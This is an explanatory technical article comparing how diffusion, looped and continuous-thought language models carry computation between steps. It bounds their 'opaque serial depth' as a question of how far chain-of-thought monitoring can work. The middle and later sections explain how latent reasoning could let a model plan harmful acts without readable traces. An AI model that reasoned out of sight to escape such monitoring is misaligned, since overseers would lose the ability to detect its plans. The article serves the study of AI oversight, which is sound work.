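# Diffusion refinement compared with looped, recurrent-depth and continuous-thought transformers as latent reasoning

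## The four designs and the question about hidden reasoning

Most language models write text one token at a time, from left to right. Diffusion language models, looped transformers and continuous-thought models depart from this pattern in different ways, but all three run a network, or part of one, several times before a piece of text is final. In looped and continuous-thought models, the extra computation stays in vectors of numbers inside the network and does not appear as text. Researchers call multi-step computation of this kind latent reasoning. Diffusion models also compute over many passes, but how far experiments and proofs about the other two apply to them depends on details in which the designs differ considerably.

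A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, each layer first brings information from other positions in the text into each position (attention), then transforms each position's vector separately. A position's vector after any layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. Designers choose the number of layers in advance, so a standard transformer uses the same depth of computation to predict the next token whether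 the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof.

### Four update rules

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, use a notation in which the rule comes to

xₜ₊₁ ~ softmax(W hₜ)

where hₜ is the last layer's hidden state at position t, W is the output matrix, and the tilde means "drawn at random from". The model appends the new token to its input and runs again. Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, and it leaves the rule as it is. A model that has to multiply 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and only then that the answer is 408. The partial results sit in the text, where later forward passes can use them and a person can read them.

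A masked diffusion model (MDM) works on a canvas, a fixed-length block of token positions that it handles together. The canvas starts out as nothing but mask symbols. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model of this kind, and mark its progress by a time t that runs from 1 (every position masked) down to 0 (none). One denoising step, from time t to a smaller time s, is

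rₛ = remask(predict(p, rₜ), s/t)

Here p is the prompt and rₜ the current canvas. The "predict" part guesses all the masked tokens at once in a full forward pass with bidirectional attention. The "remask" part turns each guess back into a mask with probability s/t and keeps the rest. With eight masked positions and four equal steps, for example, the model first guesses all eight tokens and keeps two on average. It then guesses the remaining six with those two tokens in view, and keeps two more. In the final step s/t is zero, so the model keeps every guess.

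LLaDA's sampler remasks only guesses made in the current step, so a token that survives one step stays for good. Nie and colleagues also tried remasking the lowest-confidence guesses instead of random ones, and in that version the sampler gives settled tokens a confidence of 1 so that they are not remasked. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) also describes masked diffusion in general as keeping tokens fixed once they are unmasked. A plain masked model therefore fills in a text more than it revises one. Some newer samplers do remask settled tokens, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats as one case of a wider family of error-correcting methods.

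Diffusion models that start from random tokens, called uniform-state models, can revise their output more easily than masked models can. Training replaces some tokens in a text with others drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the model learns to recover the originals. Since no symbol marks a position as unfinished, the model can change any token at any step. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes the models' ability to correct themselves to this freedom. However, they fit text somewhat less well than masked models do.

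DiffusionGemma is the uniform-state model that matters most here. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google fine-tuned Gemma 4, an ordinary autoregressive model, to refine blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the sampler at each step keeps the tokens where the model's prediction is fairly certain and replaces the others with fresh random ones. After the last step, it takes the most probable token at every position, appends the finished block to the prompt and starts a new one. DiffusionGemma also passes a set of vectors from step to step alongside the tokens, which is called self-conditioning.

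A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same block of layers repeatedly before producing an output. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens and released it as Huginn-0125. It has three parts. A prelude P of two layers turns the input tokens x into vectors e. A recurrent block R of four layers updates a latent state s as many times as the user likes. A coda C, two layers and the output matrix, turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token. In symbols,

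e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, p = C(sᵣ)

with random noise as the starting state s₀. Note that every loop receives e afresh. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, the method of finding a minimum by repeated small steps downhill, which has to consult the data at each step; a loop that saw the input only at the start would, they argue, be unstable. With 32 loops the model's eight physical layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The model then samples one token and starts over for the next, so Huginn is still autoregressive, and its loops all happen inside the production of a single token. They are not free. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, each extra loop is another full pass through the shared block, and the user waits for all of them.

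A continuous-thought model feeds a final hidden state back as the next input in place of a token. Hao and colleagues call their version COCONUT, for Chain of Continuous Thought. While it is in its latent mode, the rule is

input at position t+1 = hₜ, in place of embedding(xₜ₊₁)

One marker token switches latent mode on and another switches it off. Between them the model samples no tokens, and after the second it writes ordinary text. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token probabilities undefined for the latent positions because they do not intend the thoughts to map back to language. Each thought has its own position in the sequence, so later thoughts can attend to earlier ones, whereas in Huginn each loop overwrites the previous loop's state.

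The designs also differ in what their developers reward during training, although the loss in every case measures how badly the model predicted some tokens. For LLaDA, Nie and colleagues take a finished text, hide each token with probability t, which is itself random, and penalise wrong guesses only at the hidden positions. Each training example is a single pass over a randomly masked text, so the procedure never runs a chain of denoising steps and grades the result. DiffusionGemma's training goes further, with a second stage that combines reinforcement learning and distillation of the sampler. Huginn's training, by contrast, runs the whole loop. Geiping and colleagues drew a random loop count, around 32 on average, and graded the final next-token prediction, with no separate target for the intermediate states. They sent the error signal back through the last eight loops.

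COCONUT needs a more elaborate training schedule. Hao and colleagues began with a pre-trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written chains of thought. Then, in stages, they replaced written steps with continuous thoughts, starting from the front of each chain. The loss is computed only on the remaining text, not on the question or the thoughts. Training therefore pushes the thoughts to help the model predict what follows, but doesn't require them to encode the steps they replaced. Some related methods are stricter. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one called CODI, which also trains the model to match its hidden states, at certain reasoning steps, to those of a teacher that reasons in writing.

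| Design | What repeats | What carries over | When output becomes fixed | What the training loss supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with CoT | The whole network, once per token | The text so far | As soon as the model samples each token | Every next token in pre-training; reinforcement learning later rewards the outcome |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA) | The whole network, once per denoising step | The partly filled canvas | Position by position, when a guess survives remasking | The original tokens at masked positions |
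| Diffusion from random tokens (DiffusionGemma) | The whole network, once per denoising step | The canvas, plus self-conditioning vectors | At the last step, for the whole canvas | The original tokens, given a corrupted canvas; then a reinforcement-learning and distillation stage |
| Looped transformer (Huginn-0125) | The four-layer recurrent block | The latent state s; the input e enters again at every loop | After the last loop, one token at a time | The next token, after a random number of loops |
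| Continuous thought (COCONUT) | The whole network, once per thought | Final hidden states, as new inputs | Thoughts never become text; answer tokens as the model samples them | The written text after the thoughts |

### Why written reasoning matters

The interest in hidden reasoning comes largely from AI safety. Developers want to know when a model is planning something it should not, and at present the easiest place to look is its chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere explain why monitoring it might work better than expected.

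Their argument starts from the direction information travels in a transformer. What layer 10 computes at one position can reach layer 11 and above, at the same position or later ones, but it cannot reach layer 3 at any position. Information can return to the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the next forward pass. A chain of computation longer than the stack of layers must therefore pass through the text. The chain of thought serves as working memory, and on a sufficiently hard task the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results.

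"Hard" here means hard to do in parallel. Adding sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions, but if many workers add pairs at the same time, they finish in four rounds. Complexity theorists would say that the sum has a shallow circuit. Geiping, Yang and Su (2025) note in *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* that fixed-depth transformers fall within TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve however long the input grows. Many useful problems probably lie outside it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence. An ordinary computer can do this planning in reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures no shallow circuit can. If dangerous behaviour calls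 for that sort of planning, a standard transformer has to do some of it in writing.

A written chain of thought may still be unintelligible, because a model could in principle use English words to mean something else. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pre-training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines the claim that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks with the claim that humans can understand that chain of thought by default. They caution that the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some harmful acts may need little reasoning. They also distinguish between models that need to reason in writing and models that only tend to, since the latter might stop.

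Repeating computation without writing text undermines the necessity half of this argument. A model with eight physical layers that can loop them 32 times before it writes a word has room for far more unwritten serial work than eight layers suggest. A model that feeds back hidden states replaces the token with a vector on the only path from the top of the stack to the bottom. Korbak and colleagues cite COCONUT and Huginn as examples when they warn that new architectures could remove the safety benefit of chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise lists the adoption of latent reasoning among the changes that could end readable reasoning.

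### The inference in five premises

Diffusion models are included here because they resemble looped models. In the Huginn paper, Geiping and colleagues consider whether their model is a diffusion model. They tried making it more like one, for instance by adding noise to the state after every loop, but this did not help in preliminary experiments. In a later paper, Geiping, Yang and Su grant that the two families have different training objectives but argue that both "recur" in a related sense. They interpret Huginn's loop as diffusion in a latent space, because the state begins as noise and the block refines it until the coda can decode it. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, masked diffusion models are equivalent in power to padded looped transformers, which have extra blank positions as parallel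 working space.

If looped and continuous-thought models do hidden reasoning, and diffusion models are much the same kind of model, then diffusion models presumably do it too. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this safety concern directly for DiffusionGemma. The model can revise a token during denoising, and tokens late in the canvas can influence earlier ones, possibly without a trace of either process in the finished text.

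Spelled out, that inference rests on five premises.

1. Repetition adds serial depth. When a model runs a network of L layers T times, each run working on the results of the one before, the longest chain of computation can be up to T × L layers long.

2. Enough information survives between steps to continue a computation. A later pass can build on an intermediate result only if the result is somewhere in what the earlier pass handed over. Otherwise the model has to work it out again from the prompt, and the extra passes do not add up to one long calculation.

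3. The designs can solve the same problems. Given suitable weights and comparable numbers of steps and positions, whatever a looped or continuous-thought model can compute, a diffusion model can compute too, and limits on one are limits on the other.

4. Training makes models use the added steps. The weights that developers actually obtain spread a problem over many passes, so that later ones do work for which the earlier ones laid the ground. A model that found its answer in the first pass and spent the others polishing the wording would not qualify.

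5. The intermediate results are unreadable. Someone who inspected what passes between steps, with the tools now available, could not tell what the model was working out.

These claims are of different kinds. How much depth repetition adds can be worked out from the architecture before training. A proof that two designs can solve the same problems shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Finding out whether a model uses its steps requires experiments on that model, so results from Huginn can't be assumed to hold for LLaDA. Readability depends partly on the decoding method, since a better one can make an opaque state legible without any change to the model.

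The premises also play different roles in the argument. A diffusion model could still do hidden reasoning even if it and looped transformers solved different sets of problems, but theorems about looped transformers could not then be assumed to apply to it. If its steps do not build on one another, or if anyone can follow the reasoning by reading the canvas as it develops, then a large number of denoising steps is not evidence of hidden reasoning.

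## What passes from one step to the next

A forward pass computes many intermediate values, most of which are lost when it ends. Whether a series of passes can carry out one long calculation depends on what the next pass receives. All information carried from one step to the next must go through this set of values, called the bottleneck, and its width differs greatly between designs.

LLaDA and Dream, a similar masked model, have the narrowest bottleneck of the diffusion models discussed here, because only tokens pass from one denoising step to the next. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sampler discards the probability distribution that the model just computed at each position it resets to a mask. The sampler also discards the hidden states at every position. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls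 this loss the "sampling wall" and illustrates it with a two-word vocabulary. Suppose a model gives the second word a probability of 51% in one case and 80% in another. If the sampler picks the second word both times, the next step receives only that word, and the difference in probability is lost.

An ordinary autoregressive model also stores attention keys and values, the vectors that each layer computed at every earlier position, so later passes can reuse them. A basic masked diffusion model doesn't store them for its canvas. Its attention runs in both directions, so changing one token changes the vectors everywhere, and the model recomputes them all from the tokens.

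DiffusionGemma passes on its tokens plus one vector per position, a mixture of token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. Residual Context Diffusion (RCD), from Hu and colleagues, adds a similar mixture to masked models. Jo and colleagues pass on the last hidden state itself along with the tokens. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (CCDD; Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a diffusion process on vectors alongside the one on tokens. Looped transformers and COCONUT have the widest channel between steps, since they pass on hidden states directly and sample no token until the loop or the series of thoughts is over.

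### One step of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and vectors from one step to the next. Before the first step, the model reads the prompt once and stores its keys and values, which stay the same throughout. The sampler fills the 256 positions of the canvas with random tokens. A matrix S, with one row per position, starts as all zeros.

At each step, the model first looks up the embeddings of the current canvas tokens. It then passes the previous step's S through a small gated network and adds the result to those embeddings, as Engels and colleagues describe. The DiffusionGemma team reports that this network has 7.8 million parameters, in a model of 25.2 billion. The combined embeddings go through the whole transformer, where canvas positions attend to one another in both directions and to the stored prompt. The transformer outputs the logits ℓ, the raw scores for every vocabulary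 entry at every position.

The sampler then divides the logits by a temperature τ, which falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.4 over the permitted steps. Dividing by a number below 1 sharpens the distribution. Two candidates that would have had probabilities of 60% and 40% get about 62% and 38% at τ = 0.8, and about 73% and 27% at τ = 0.4. From the sharpened scores the model computes the new matrix,

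S = softmax(ℓ/τ) × W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, with one row for each vocabulary entry. If a position has "eight" at 70% and "nine" at 30%, its row of S is 0.7 times the embedding of "eight" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "nine".

Next the sampler draws a candidate token at each position, independently of the others. The DiffusionGemma team warns that this can produce inconsistencies, since no position sees what the others have drawn. A text that could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles might come out with "New Angeles". The sampler therefore keeps only some of the candidates. It ranks positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is (zero means certainty), and keeps the largest set of low-entropy positions for which

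(sum of their entropies) − (largest entropy among them) ≤ 0.1

Google describes this as a bound on mutual information, meaning roughly how far the kept tokens might depend on one another. The largest entropy is subtracted from the sum because the tokens together are at least as uncertain as the most uncertain one, so the remainder is the most dependence that drawing them independently could miss. With entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 1.20, for example, the sampler keeps the first three tokens, since 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. Adding the fourth would give 1.55 − 1.20 = 0.35, which is too much. A single token always passes because the difference is zero.

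At every position outside the set, the sampler replaces the candidate with a new random token. It also chooses the set again at each step, so a token kept at step 5 can be replaced at step 6 if the model's confidence in it has fallen. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* presents this as a form of self-correction.

Under these rules, the vector adds little where the model is nearly certain, because the mixture is almost the same as the embedding of the token that the sampler kept. Where the model is uncertain, the token on the canvas is random noise, so the row of S is the only record at that position of what the last pass computed.

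Generation stops early once entropy is low and the predictions have settled, after about 12 steps on average and 48 at most. The model then runs the finished block through its encoder and adds the resulting keys and values to the store. The next block starts with S reset to zero, so the vectors don't carry over from one block to the next.

### How much room a step has

A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 (2¹⁸) entries, about the size of DiffusionGemma's, can carry at most 18 bits. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers (a round width for illustration, not DiffusionGemma's own) can hold 32,768 bits, about 1,800 times as much. Over a canvas of 256 positions, the tokens take up 576 bytes and the vectors about a megabyte.

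A mixture of embeddings is a vector, like a hidden state, but it can't take every value because it always lies between the embeddings of actual tokens. Engels and colleagues call it a transformed version of the last activation, weighted towards the likelier tokens. In exact arithmetic, the transformation may lose no information. Suppose a model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and logits, as many do, and the embeddings don't all lie in a single hyperplane. The mixture is then the gradient of a strictly convex function of the final hidden state (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, up to a constant factor for temperature). Such a function never has the same gradient at two different points, so the mixture would determine the hidden state completely.

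Real hardware, however, rounds numbers, and sixteen-bit numbers hold only two or three significant digits. Once a model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the mixture equals that token's embedding to within rounding error, and nearly all other information about the hidden state is lost. The mixture therefore carries more information when the probability is spread over many tokens, and less as it concentrates on one.

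Capacity is only an upper limit on how much information a step passes on. To use it, a network must have learned to store useful information and read it back. It could fill all 32,768 bits with a redundant encoding of one likely token. Engels and colleagues found that a few probable tokens per position were enough to preserve DiffusionGemma's benchmark scores, which suggests that it leaves most of its capacity unused. Even 18 bits can be enough for some steps. When multiplying 17 by 24, for example, a step only has to pass on the partial product 340, which takes a token or two.

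Bits are also a poor measure of computation. A looped transformer that starts from a fixed state computes its later states from the prompt alone, so in the information-theoretic sense those states add nothing to the prompt. They are useful because they hold results that the next step would otherwise have to recompute. The argument from looped models to diffusion models depends on whether a step passes on such results, and we can't determine that from the size of the channel.

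### Canvases that a model can write on once, or many times

In a plain masked model, where written tokens stay fixed, the canvas also limits the number of steps that can change the text. Each such step must turn at least one mask into a token, so a canvas of L positions can change at most L times. If a step fills no masks, the next pass starts from the same input, apart from the time value in models that take one, and makes much the same predictions again. In a run of 1,000 steps on a canvas of 256 positions, at least 744 steps would change nothing.

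Most users run fewer steps than there are positions, because diffusion gets its speed from writing tokens in parallel. A model that fixes four tokens per step finishes a 256-token canvas in 64 steps instead of the 256 needed at one token per step, so later passes have 192 fewer intermediate canvases to build on.

Writing each token only once also limits what a model can conceal. When tokens are the only carrier between steps, an intermediate result survives a step only if the sampler fixes it on the canvas, where it stays. The finished text therefore contains every token that was passed from one step to a later one. It doesn't show the order in which the tokens appeared, or the earlier patterns of remaining masks, which may also have carried a little information.

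If the sampler can turn written tokens back into masks, the canvas never runs out of masks, and its length no longer limits the number of useful steps. This differs from "remasking" as Hu and colleagues use the word, which means resetting the positions that the sampler did not select and leaves written tokens unchanged. Random-token noise also removes this limit, because every position stays open to change until the end.

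DiffusionGemma runs at most 48 steps on 256 positions, so a limit of 256 steps would never have constrained it. The revisable canvas lets it write a provisional token, use it in later passes and then overwrite it. That token would appear in a record of the canvas after every step, but not in the finished text.

### Adding a vector channel

Hu and colleagues began from the observation that the discarded distributions contain useful guesses. In LLaDA, many of the tokens in a finished answer already appear among the model's top five predictions for their positions at early steps. RCD feeds those predictions back. For each position that is still masked, it computes the probability-weighted mixture of embeddings, Δ, and builds the next input as

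(1 − α) × embedding(mask) + α × Δ

The weight α is the entropy of the prediction divided by the maximum possible entropy, so less certain positions pass on more. With a vocabulary of 262,144, a position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 18, so α is about 0.06. The input there remains mostly a mask, with a small contribution from the two candidates.

Jo and colleagues form the next input by adding the previous step's last hidden state to the token's embedding, rescaling the state so that it doesn't outweigh the token. They considered passing on the probabilities instead, but chose the hidden state because it has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has entries. Huginn's loop also feeds the input back in at every round alongside a latent state, but in Jo and colleagues' method the tokens change between rounds as the sampler draws them.

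CCDD gives the vectors their own diffusion process. Alongside the masked tokens, the model keeps a noisy vector for each position, whose target is the embedding that a separate pre-trained network, such as Qwen3-Embedding, computes from the finished text. One network takes both the tokens and the vectors as input, predicts clean versions of both, and updates each by its own rule. Zhou and colleagues remove noise from the vectors faster than they reveal tokens, so the vectors can serve as a rough plan for the wording. Their main language models use only 32 numbers per vector, or 512 bits at 16 bits each.

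Zhou and colleagues kept the tokens because diffusion on vectors alone has worked poorly for text. According to the DiffusionGemma team, one reason is that valid tokens occupy a tiny part of the vector space, so a process that moves freely through it tends to drift into regions that decode to nonsense. Sampling a token discards information, but it brings the process back to actual words.

| Method | Model | Test | Tokens only | With vectors |
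|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (Jo and colleagues) | Masked model, 85 million parameters | Game of 24 | 47% | 63% |
| RCD (Hu and colleagues) | LLaDA, 8 billion | MinervaMath | 31.1% | 37.0% |
| RCD | SDAR, 8 billion, blocks of 64 tokens | MATH500 | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| RCD | The same SDAR model | AIME 2024 | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| CCDD (Zhou and colleagues) | Models of 6 million | Countdown | 52.0% (20 steps) | 67.8% (2 steps) |

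In Game of 24 and Countdown, the model must find a formula that reaches a target from given numbers; the other tests are sets of mathematics problems. SDAR is a family of models that, like DiffusionGemma, write text one block at a time. The large improvement on AIME is from about two correct answers out of 30 to between five and six, averaged over 16 attempts. Hu and colleagues also report that RCD matches the ordinary sampler's best AIME accuracy in as little as a quarter or a fifth of the steps.

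Zhou and colleagues also prove that diffusion on vectors can imitate any looped transformer. The argument is short. Let Φ be the looped block and T the number of loops. A deterministic vector-diffusion sampler moves its state z along a velocity v in steps of size 1/T. If the velocity is v = T × (Φ(z) − z), one step gives

z + (1/T) × T × (Φ(z) − z) = Φ(z)

which is exactly one loop. The proof establishes that a suitable velocity exists. It doesn't make it likely that training would produce it, since a denoiser learns to move towards the embedding of a finished text, and no part of its objective rewards copying the loops of another network. Their further theorem, that diffusion on vectors is strictly more expressive than diffusion on tokens, compares the intermediate states the two can pass through. A process on continuous values can reach states that a process on a finite set cannot, which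 is true but leaves open whether it solves more problems.

### What the gains show

RCD offers fairly good evidence that a masked model performs worse when it discards its predictions. More training doesn't seem to account for the difference. Hu and colleagues trained the ordinary SDAR model for eight epochs, against five for RCD, and it reached 68.0% on MATH500, still more than six points behind. The use of a second network doesn't explain the difference either. RCD's training relies on a small reference model to supply mixtures, and one version also uses it to start generation. But starting from zeros gave 75.6% on MATH500 and starting from random values gave 77.4%, both better than the 74.2% with the reference model's predictions.

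Better coordination between positions is a more serious rival explanation. If several positions draw tokens at once, mixtures let each see which way the others were leaning at the previous step, and this could prevent clashes without any long calculation taking place. The LLaDA results count against it to some extent, because the sampler there fixed one token per step and no two could clash. The gain on MinervaMath was still nearly six points. (Those runs did start from the reference model's predictions, which muddies the comparison a little.)

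These results don't measure the effect of discarding hidden states, because RCD restores only predictions. Jo and colleagues do carry hidden states over, but they don't compare them with mixtures in the same model. Hu and colleagues made that comparison on a four-billion-parameter SDAR model. After one epoch of training, RCD scored 66.2% on MATH500, while the version with hidden states could not produce coherent text. They attribute this to the hidden-state values, which are much larger than embedding values and overwhelm the input. However, they were adapting an existing model with little training. A model trained to carry hidden states over from the start might well behave differently, as the smaller models of Jo and colleagues did.

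The most direct evidence that something accumulates over many steps comes from a reset experiment by Jo and colleagues. They generated text in 1,024 steps and, every k steps, replaced the carried hidden state with one newly computed from the current canvas. The text improved as k increased. Because the model still had a fresh hidden state after each reset, the improvement must have come from carrying the state for longer. However, they measured quality by how probable the text was under GPT-2 Large, which rewards fluency and provides little evidence about reasoning.

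The language-modelling gains of CCDD are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that it lowers perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 35% on one dataset, but the variant that achieves this does about four times as much attention computation as the baseline. Its vectors also come from a network already trained on a great deal of other text. During testing, the vectors may reveal the answer, because they are noisy embeddings of the text the model has to predict. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and blank out the vectors at masked positions. Their simplest variant scores 11.67 without this precaution and 29.18 with it. Some leakage probably remains, because Qwen3's embedding of a visible word depends on the words around it, including hidden ones. With embeddings from an older network, RoBERTa, they could prevent this by masking the text before embedding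 it, and the improvement over their masked baseline was then about 10%.

Their Countdown results avoid the leak, since the model has to generate its own answer. They include a looped transformer of the same size, which solved 60.6% of the problems with two loops and 68.2% with three. A masked diffusion model solved 52.0% with twenty steps. On this puzzle, at 6 million parameters, two or three rounds that keep the full hidden state beat twenty that keep only tokens. But the training also differed. The looped model was trained on the result of running all its loops, whereas the masked model was trained only on single steps.

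That difference in training matters more for hidden reasoning than the width of the channel. Jo and colleagues train their model with two passes, one that produces a hidden state and one that uses it, but they block the error signal from reaching the first. The model is therefore trained to read its memory but not directly trained to store anything useful there. RCD's training also covers one step at a time, using mixtures from the frozen reference model. CCDD supervises its vectors at every noise level, but the target is always the embedding of the finished text. All three methods therefore encourage the model to fill the channel with guesses about the output. Huginn and COCONUT, by contrast, are trained with an error signal that runs back through several loops or thoughts, with no set target for what those states should contain.

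## How much unreadable serial computation each design allows

When each pass can build on the one before, many short passes can add up to one long calculation. How much of it stays hidden depends on the number of operations in a pass, the number of passes, and whether anyone can read the states between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine these into one number, the opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations uninterrupted by a state counted as interpretable. Developers can estimate it from a design before training the model, but they first have to decide which states are interpretable. For DiffusionGemma, that decision changes the result by a factor of 26.

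### Counting operations in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because "layer" is an informal term. It isn't clear whether a step that only rescales a vector is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a single matrix multiplication.

A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. Each gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or applies a piecewise smooth function to one number. Information flows only forwards, so a network that runs many times becomes many copies of itself joined end to end. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so any number of gates working in parallel count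 as one step.

The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, counting only circuits whose size grows polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, almost any function would be shallow, because a giant lookup table could store an answer for every possible input.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound, and the network's own code already describes one. The algorithm works as follows:

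1. Mark the states that count as interpretable, including the overall input and output.
2. From each marked state, trace back through everything that feeds into it, and stop at the next marked state on every path.
3. Add up the depth along each path. A gate counts as 1. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add pairs in parallel rounds.
4. Take the largest total.

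Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in two rounds (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
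- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, is a loose upper bound. The exact depth is 1, because the network turns one number into one number through a function whose graph consists of straight pieces, and any such function counts as a single gate under the rules. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for language models, which take in thousands of numbers at once, but all the depth figures that follow are also upper bounds.

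Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open autoregressive models, has a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T on a text of T tokens. That gives 11,522 for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for the maximum of 131,072, so making the text 128 times as long raises the bound by only about 1%. They also released a calculator that reads a model's code and computes a bound in seconds. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are 27% to 29% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways to tighten the bound.

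### How depth grows in each design

Most of a transformer's depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. If a hidden state has D numbers, a sum over it takes about log D rounds, and attention over T tokens takes about log T. A forward pass through L layers therefore has a depth of

O(L × (log T + log D))

where O means "at most proportional to". For an autoregressive model with a readable chain of thought, this is the whole opaque serial depth, however long the response. Every token it writes is an interpretable state, so the count starts again after each one.

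A continuous-thought model writes no tokens between thoughts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether someone could still read the thoughts with the logit lens, a method that projects an internal vector onto the vocabulary. For the calculation, they assume that nobody can. The longest path then runs through the whole network once per thought, and with N thoughts the bound becomes

O(N × L × (log T + log D))

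The factor of N comes from sending information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. An older kind of recurrent network also passes a vector from one token to the next, but within the same layer. A path through it can move up a layer or along to the next token, but never down, so the bound is O((L + T) × log D), where the numbers of layers and tokens are added instead of multiplied.

For diffusion models, the bound depends on whether the canvas passed between denoising steps is readable. If only tokens pass between steps and they count as interpretable, the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however many steps the model runs. The full computation may still be very long, but its intermediate results appear as tokens after each step. If the state between steps is unreadable, k steps have roughly k times the opaque serial depth of one.

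### The two figures for DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and vectors between denoising steps, so Engels and colleagues ran the calculator for both a readable and an unreadable bottleneck, with a context of 256,000 tokens. If the bottleneck is unreadable, the bound for the maximum of 48 steps is 608,016. If it is readable, only one step counts and the bound is 23,571. These bounds are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model from which Google built DiffusionGemma.

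Forty-eight steps is the worst case. Engels and colleagues say that the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps and that the depth is then about a third of the maximum. A straight line between their two bounds gives a rough figure. From one step to 48, the bound rises by 584,445, which is exactly 12,435 for each of the 47 additional steps. On that basis, 12 steps come to 160,356 and 16 steps to 210,096, or about 7.6 and 9.9 times the bound for Gemma 4. (This interpolation is plain arithmetic on the published bounds, not a result that Engels and colleagues report.)

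The 48 steps are only 28.6 times as deep as one pass of Gemma, partly because of how the calculator counts sorting. Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The code sorts the tokens by expert so that it can process them in batches, then puts them back in order. The calculator counts this sorting as depth, although Engels and colleagues explain that it only serves efficiency and adds no real depth. Gemma 4 31B, which has more parameters but no experts, gets a bound of only 13,750.

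Sorting takes more rounds when there are more tokens, so it probably inflates Gemma's pass over 256,000 tokens more than it inflates a denoising step over 256 tokens. The ratio would probably be higher without sorting. The asymptotic formulas leave sorting out and give a ratio of about one per denoising step, so the total would be at most 48, and 12 to 16 in normal use.

Even if the vectors are unreadable, they reset to zero at the start of each block, so an opaque path can run through at most 48 steps, however many blocks the model writes. In a continuous-thought model, the only limit is the number of thoughts its developers allow.

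### A rule that developers can apply before training

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) replace the open question of what is interpretable with a fixed rule. They developed the resulting measure, NLS depth ("natural-language-rooted node-separated depth"), at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a separate proposal, Redwood Research asks AI companies to share evidence about their architectures regularly, for example every six months, and potentially whenever a new design significantly increases the NLS depth of a near-frontier model. This requires a rule that can be applied before training begins.

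A state counts as interpretable under the rule if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code and images qualify as well as prose.
- The state can hold only tokens that got their meaning from pre-training, apart from a few markers with a meaning of their own, such as "end of text". This excludes hidden states, mixtures of embeddings and newly invented tokens.
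- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
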